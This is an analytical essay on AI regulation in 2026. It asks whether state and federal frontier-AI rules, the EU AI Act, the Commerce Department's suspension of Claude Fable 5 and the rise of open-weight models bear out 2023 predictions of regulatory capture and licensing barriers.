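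The midterm elections on 3 November were unfavourable to opponents of state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, and Democrats took both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence of voters' views on preemption, though. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres, and those who were angry may have been thinking of electricity bills.

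### Where the bill stands

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors.

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that changes the preemption clause to floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new version would also widen incident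 reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will die and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass Trahan's version in the House on their own, but would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a floor that lets California and New York go further is close to the opposite. Congress is now unlikely to enact full preemption, and it is far from certain to enact a floor.

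### Is preemption a moat?

Supporters of preemption argue that it helps newcomers, because Google can afford lawyers for fifty different state laws and a start-up can't. This applies the fixed-cost argument of 2023 to state laws. For example, a newcomer might expect $10 million of profit after paying to develop its model. If ten states each imposed a separate compliance cost of $1.5 million, the $15 million total would keep it out, while a single federal rule costing $5 million would not.

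But state laws overlap, and a company that has written one safety plan can reuse most of it. If the first state costs $1.5 million and each of the other nine costs $200,000 for extra paperwork, the total is $3.3 million, which is less than the cost of the federal rule in the example. We therefore can't infer much about the total cost from the number of state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed SB 1047, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few of those laws concerned frontier models.

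The argument that state AI laws burden start-ups is weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would override, because SB 53 reserves its full duties for large developers. State rules on how businesses use AI are a bigger concern for a young company selling an AI tool for hiring or medical advice, and the bill leaves those rules in place. Its preemption clause would mostly relieve the largest developers, who would take on federal audits in exchange. The moratorium and Executive Order 14365 reached further, so they offered more to small firms, but they would also have left the public with much less protection.

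CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is little evidence of who would gain a competitive advantage.

OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to remove the patchwork of state AI laws, and CCIA fought state bills one by one, including a broad Connecticut law that Governor Ned Lamont signed over its objections. This behaviour makes more sense if the companies mainly wanted lower costs and fewer duties, the motive behind weak-rule capture, than if they wanted an entry barrier. The patchwork could have served as a barrier, because incumbents could have paid for lawyers in every state while smaller rivals struggled to do so.

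A second worry is that, under full preemption, a company that won over one federal office would get favorable rules nationwide. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, to set minimum requirements for safety plans, license the evaluators and adjust the thresholds. When states can act, a company that defeats a bill in one state may face a similar bill in another. That happened after SB 1047 failed in California, and the companies ended up accepting laws in both California and New York.

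Capture would also be harder to detect if every state had to follow one set of AI rules. Economists were able to compare the federal airline system with California's unregulated airlines, but they would have no stricter or looser state AI rules for comparison.

The bill's sponsors included some protection against capture. Evaluators would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and the government's auditors would report on them every year. Officials could only raise the thresholds, so a captured agency could not lower them to burden start-ups, but it could raise them until fewer incumbents were covered. The bill therefore guards better against capture that creates entry barriers than against capture that weakens the rules.

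Trahan's floor would deal with part of this, because an agency that became lenient could no longer prevent California from being strict. It would also bring back some of the patchwork, because developers would have to follow the strictest rule on each point. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state deadline of 24 hours would stand, but one of 15 days would be preempted. The July version offered the industry full preemption, but CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it. CCIA has less reason to like the new version. Much still depends on wording that Trahan has not published, above all on whether a state law covering models below 10^26 operations would count as stronger than a federal law that does not cover them.

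## What the enacted rules require and whom they cover

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the start of December 2026, and none of the administration's actions against state AI laws is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out. The state laws therefore still stand.

The fourth step of the 2023 prediction was that governments would enact licensing. None of the rules in this table meets the strict test for licensing.

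| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Permission needed? | Open weights and small firms | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences) and owners of very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | No | No exemption for either | None set in the order | Revoked, January 2025 |
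| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | All makers of such models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk reduction and incident reports | No, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn | Open models skip most documentation, unless above the threshold; no revenue exemption | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
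| California SB 53, September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | No | Open weights treated like closed ones; smaller firms owe a short report and incident reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025, amended March 2026 | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement and share the regulator's costs | No, but large developers must file and pay | As in California; university research exempt | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
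| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No | Framework and audit for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Organisations that assess AI systems | Standards and a state register for evaluators | No | Aimed at evaluators, whatever the developer's size | No fine aimed at developers | Signed |
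| Colorado's rewritten AI Act, May 2026 | Businesses, according to how they use AI | Mainly notice | No | No compute threshold | State consumer-protection law | Replaced the 2024 act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | Does not bind other firms | None | Voluntary |

### Biden's order and the European Act

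Biden signed his order five months after Altman's testimony. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order had no revenue test, so a small company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would have had the same duty to report as Google. No publicly known model had reached that figure when Biden signed.

A Federalist Society commentary argued that the order bore the "fingerprints of industry insiders" and would help the industry's largest companies, much as Ben Horowitz argued. The writer cited no clause that would do so, and wrongly listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. On open weights, the order required only a study. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Trump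 revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The EU AI Act requires more of developers than any of the American rules. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model's weights under a free and open licence, along with its architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

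European developers have to notify the Commission when they reach the threshold, but they can release the model without its approval. The Commission can later have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. This power is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the company can sell the model until an official objects. Neither California nor New York gave its officials a similar power.

### One law in three states

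The state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers, those above the $500 million threshold, to write a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to reduce the danger and how they protect unreleased weights. They must follow the framework, review it every year and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

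SB 53 therefore goes a little beyond disclosure, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it by publishing the new version, with a reason, within 30 days. This arrangement is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024. In its findings, the legislature said the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not every company reported consistently.

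SB 53 required independent audits when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it in 2025. The committee delayed the audits to 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. The enacted law does not require audits, but a large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment.

New York's law changed even more. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's negotiated version has no such ban. It also replaced the compute test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These changes would have been a setback for the incumbents if they had wanted a law that smaller rivals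 could not afford.

One New York provision resembles a licence. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5 percent or more. But the provision is a registration requirement, because the act does not make filing depend on whether the model is safe.

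The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers. The office can also write rules requiring further reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm summary. People who fear that registration leads to licensing could reasonably point to this office, although it would need a new law to turn its filing requirement into an approval requirement.

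Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, and explains any failures. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A bad report does not stop the company from selling the model. Because the audit tests compliance with the act, a company with a weak framework could pass by following that framework faithfully.

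Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. In practice a company will have to meet the strictest version of each duty, which means New York's filing, Illinois's audit, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days.

### Evaluators, Colorado and the White House Accord

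Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The official version of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is 1,669 words long. An earlier draft would have set up a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

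State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The two laws put their requirements on evaluators, but they could still affect competition if customers or insurers began to insist on a registered evaluator's approval, since a small developer would then have to buy an assessment that no law required.

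Colorado moved towards lighter rules. Its 2024 act covered decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and would have required businesses to assess their systems for discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, as saying the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

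This is the clearest case of a rule getting weaker after a company sued over it. It is less clear that the company caused the change, because the federal government was also suing and Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original act. The case also doesn't fit well with the idea that incumbents use rules against newcomers, since xAI was a challenger to the established laboratories.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It places no new duty on other companies, and a signatory that breaks its promise faces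 no fine. The companies agreed to it three weeks after OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation.

### Three companies under these rules

Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to adapt it to screen job applications. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computation on the model. The start-up has used one percent of that amount, so it has no obligations under either law. Illinois also counts material modifications to an earlier model when it measures computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Even if a court added the original training run to its total, the start-up would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements because its revenue is too low.

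European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a maker only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For this model that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, 67 times what the start-up used. The start-up's main burden comes from what its product does. Hiring software is "high-risk" under the EU Act, and the duties in Colorado's law also depend on how businesses use AI. The duties under both laws would apply even if the start-up had built a much smaller model from scratch.

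The second company has $50 million in revenue and publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California it must publish a report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and formats the model handles, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card (the technical summary that developers usually publish) will do if it includes these details. The company must also report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the act provides no fine if this company fails to publish its report.

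SB 53 also does not prevent developers from releasing model weights. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model, and its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. It does not include SB 1047's duty of care over versions adapted by other people. New York copied these definitions.

The same company would have far more obligations in Europe. Its model was trained with well over 10^25 operations, so it loses the open-source exemption, and the Act has no revenue threshold. The company could argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation, but otherwise it has the same duties as Google. A developer that released a smaller open model, trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

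The third company, with more than $500 million in revenue, is subject to all the requirements. It must publish and follow a framework in all three states, file and pay in New York, hire an auditor for Illinois and carry out the EU's systemic-risk duties. Closed and open-weight developers of this size have largely the same obligations. The $500 million includes the revenue of affiliates under common control, so a start-up that Google bought would count as large immediately, while one in which Google held a small stake would not.

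### The cost of compliance

The European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is €9,000 to €14,500, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. A supporting study estimated that a firm without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

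If the start-up with the hiring tool expected to make €250,000 after development costs, it could easily afford the €14,500, but a €330,000 quality system would keep it out. The study's €330,000 figure is high for a small firm that can adapt its existing procedures, and it predates the final text. Still, the strongest official evidence for a fixed-cost barrier concerns ordinary products used to make decisions about people, and the Commission proposed the rules for those products two years before the 2023 warnings of catastrophe.

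The Commission's assessment does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added them later. California's act contains no estimate of what developers will spend. Under New York's act, large developers will pay "pro rata shares" of the office's costs, but the act gives no sum. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois can also charge large developers pro rata. The test can therefore use only illustrative numbers for these laws.

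If the framework, the filings and the audit cost a large developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. Relative to revenue, the burden would be 20 times heavier on the smaller company, as the 2023 critics would expect. But $5 million is small next to the cost of a leading model, so it would stop the smaller company from building its next model only if the company expected that model to make less than $5 million after development costs.

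The revenue threshold also slightly penalizes growth. A company that crosses it takes on the $5 million cost the following year. If the company kept half of every extra dollar of sales, it would need another $10 million in sales, or 2 percent more, to cover that cost. This might lead a company to delay a contract until January, but it is unlikely to make one give up on competing with OpenAI.

How regulators divide their costs among developers could also matter. If New York spent $10 million a year and split it equally among five large developers, each would pay $2 million, whether its revenue was $501 million or $100 billion. If the costs were split by revenue, the smallest would pay almost nothing. An incumbent that wanted to burden a newcomer would ask for equal shares, so the rules that set the split are worth watching.

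On these numbers, the American laws have not created a barrier to entry for smaller companies. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the exemptions achieve this. California also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would help newcomers by reducing the cost of developing a model, but that part of the act applies only if the legislature funds it. The exemptions could also change, since the legislators noted that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need further laws.

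Europe's threshold comes closer to being a barrier for newcomers. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could spend on one model. The maximum fine is also a larger share of revenue for small companies. It is €15 million for a developer with €50 million in revenue, or 30 percent, and €300 million for one with €10 billion, or 3 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the small company would probably pay much less than the maximum. The incumbents had lobbied Brussels for lighter duties, so even if the threshold shuts out some newcomers, that is poor evidence that the incumbents captured the law.

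The American fines alone, by contrast, give large companies little reason to comply. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, Illinois's $3 million maximum for a repeated violation is 0.03 percent of revenue, about a hundredth of the European maximum. If a proper audit cost more than $3 million, a company that cared only about money would do better to skip it and pay the fine, at least until the state counted several violations. Reputation and the threat of private lawsuits will probably keep most companies from doing this.

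### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two strongest models, which it had only just released. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it complied by switching the models off for everyone.

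Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the authority Lutnick claimed. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation is aimed at specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person.

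The legal case was also weak because using a chatbot is not obviously an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export only if it amounts to a "release". A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on many such answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

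On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department ended the controls a week later, after an 18-day suspension. Courts may never settle whether the order was lawful, and a company facing the next such order will have to decide within hours whether to obey. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes.

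The government's technical case is also in dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and claimed that other public models could find them without a workaround. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the threat, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called it overstated in an open letter, Spencer Fane reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

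The government can therefore block a frontier model without a licensing law, at least when the model runs on an American company's servers. Trump's 2 June order on voluntary reviews had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet a letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June described Lutnick's action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model. That description is right in substance, because for 18 days Anthropic needed an official's approval to offer Fable to much of the world, and in practice to anyone.

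Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. He reserved the right to reimpose them. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, but Spencer Fane describes a formal withdrawal for both models, with no published criteria for reimposing the controls. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. Companies will find a voluntary review hard to refuse if refusing could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

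It is unclear whether this was the capture that critics predicted in 2023. The order hurt an incumbent, and Anthropic opposed it, while repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House before the letter. Amazon builds its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

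The larger worry is how this kind of power affects newcomers. A licensing agency that rules before training lets a company find out early whether it can sell its model, whereas an export-control letter arrives after the company has paid for development. The illustrative newcomer makes a $30 million profit before paying for its model and compliance, and $5 million after. If the risk that the government blocks the model and wipes out the $30 million exceeds one in six, the venture is no longer worth starting. A large company can spread the risk over several models and keep older ones running, as Anthropic did.

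Newcomers would also find the settlement hard to match. Anthropic promised early government access to its models and dedicated computing power for joint research with officials. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, Spencer Fane reports. If Commerce adopted that scale, the largest companies would have helped write the standard officials use to decide whether to block a rival's model. There is no evidence that they intend this, and a common scale might have prevented the dispute over Fable. Still, Commerce adopting the scale is a more plausible route to entry-barrier capture than anything in the state laws.

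Open-weight developers are in a different position because, as the Harvard Law Review's blog notes, export regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Once a developer has published a model's weights, Lutnick could send a letter forbidding further releases but could not undo the publication of those weights.

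## Open-weight models and new competitors

Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter took a closed model off the market, but American officials have so far not stopped any developer from publishing weights. The last step of the 2023 prediction was that licensing would shut out open models and smaller rivals. We can't test this directly, because no government passed a licensing law of the kind the critics described, but we can still check whether open models and newcomers lost ground and, if so, why.

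### Washington's policy on open weights

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, studied open weights as Biden's executive order required (NTIA, 2024). It considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while staying ready to act, and accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it lacked evidence about marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people could already do without them. It also kept open the option of restricting some future class of models.

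Bill Gurley claimed in 2023 that incumbents were giving officials a negative message about open source. If that message had persuaded officials, this study was the obvious place for its influence to show, but the study supported open weights.

The only American rule aimed at model weights themselves covered closed models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on certain closed weights and on advanced chips, as FedScoop reported in *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia and a large technology trade group objected. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, known as the "AI Diffusion Rule," and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

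Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond tolerating open models and encouraged them. The plan, as quoted by FedScoop, argued that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American research.

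In August 2026 the White House showed the leading companies its framework for voluntary testing before release. According to unnamed people cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials might test open models later if their abilities improved sharply. Exempting open models is a strange choice on safety grounds, since nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. The exemption also favours open developers over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the reverse of what the critics expected.

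### Restrictions on Chinese models

Washington has been much less friendly to open models from China. The dispute is largely about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and other Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

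Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere also use it, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation, though Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. The US companies have mostly defended themselves by technical means. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the conversation history they send to Claude, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

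The government has restricted its own use of Chinese models. On 19 October the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, including outside services that use the model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Private companies can still use them. In November officials were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as an attempt to "name and shame" without new restrictions.

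Two House committees proposed further restrictions on 20 November. Their chairmen want Chinese models banned from all federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The committees also want an American alternative, and a bill to promote one had advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

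At the start of December 2026, an American company could still publish the weights of any model it had built, and any private business could download a Chinese model.

### Who released what

Meta dominated the first phase. After the LLaMA leak, it published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which came close to the best closed models in performance. The French start-up Mistral published its first model in September 2023.

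Chinese developers then took the lead. DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step, came out in January 2025. Alibaba published several versions of Qwen, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019, in August 2025. In early November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

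Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Elon Musk's xAI were all founded in 2023, the year of the prediction. Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned most loudly about a cartel, led a large investment in Mistral that December, giving it a stake in a company that a cartel would have hurt.

American businesses use these models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, mostly Chinese, received 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses. The traffic was counted in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenRouter's customers tend to compare models, so the share is probably lower among companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

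Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, avoided paying for the most expensive part of developing its own coding model by building on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. SpaceX later bought the company.

### How far behind the open models are

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical method from educational testing estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models evaluated on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points.

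Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. The uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the gap between any two models is much less certain than the average gap.

The lag also varies by skill. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

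Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares commercial models, calculates its Intelligence Index differently. Version 5, published on 27 October, averages nine evaluations, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Developers cannot see the questions or answers for 60 percent of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32.

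The best open model was only 3 points behind on the previous version of the index but 12 points behind on Version 5, most likely because of the new tests. Private tests are a better guide because developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. The private test results suggest that the older figures overstated how well open models performed, and Epoch's four-month estimate may be a little optimistic for the same reason.

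PYMNTS wrote in November that the gap had narrowed again. This was true for open-weight models, because the release of K3.1 Pro had cut their distance from the leader from 26 points to 12. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If K3.1 Pro's score has not changed, it is now 19 points behind.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far each open model lags by counting the days since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on one fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Most open models are two to six months behind, with no clear trend since 2024.

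### Closed flagships and the money

Being a few months behind reduces open models' revenue more than their usage. Uren reports that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models handle 60 percent of tokens and closed models charge 30 times as much per token, open models get less than 5 percent of the revenue. If closed models charge only five times as much, open models get 23 percent. The incumbents can therefore keep most of the revenue on a service like OpenRouter even after losing most of the traffic.

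Also, only a few companies make the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its ranking, and Google came next. New firms can catch up, as xAI did when its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index in July 2025, about two years after the company started. But xAI had the backing of the world's richest man. Meta's capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024, much of it for servers and data centres, and the largest technology companies have spent more each year since.

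Several developers that built their reputation on open models now keep their best ones closed. In April 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, only through its own services. Epoch scored it at 155, higher than any open model at the time. Meta still publishes the weights of weaker models, such as Muse Glimmer. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller Qwen models. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher.

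Meta's change is the most awkward for the 2023 critics, because Yann LeCun had predicted that regulation would wipe out open models, and no American law pushed Meta to close its flagship. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He may have meant it, but after spending tens of billions of dollars, Meta also had an obvious reason to stop giving the product away.

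### Training costs and compliance costs

The dollar figures below are rough estimates, calculated from the training computation listed in Epoch's table of models at a flat rate of $100 million per 10^26 operations. They leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, close to what this rate gives for the later V3.2.

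| Model | Release | Weights | Epoch score | Training operations | Cost at the flat rate | Compute thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 126 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $21 million | EU |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 147 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | $500 million | EU and American |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 141 | 4.9 × 10^24 | $4.9 million | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | $66 million | EU |
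| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $4.2 million | None |
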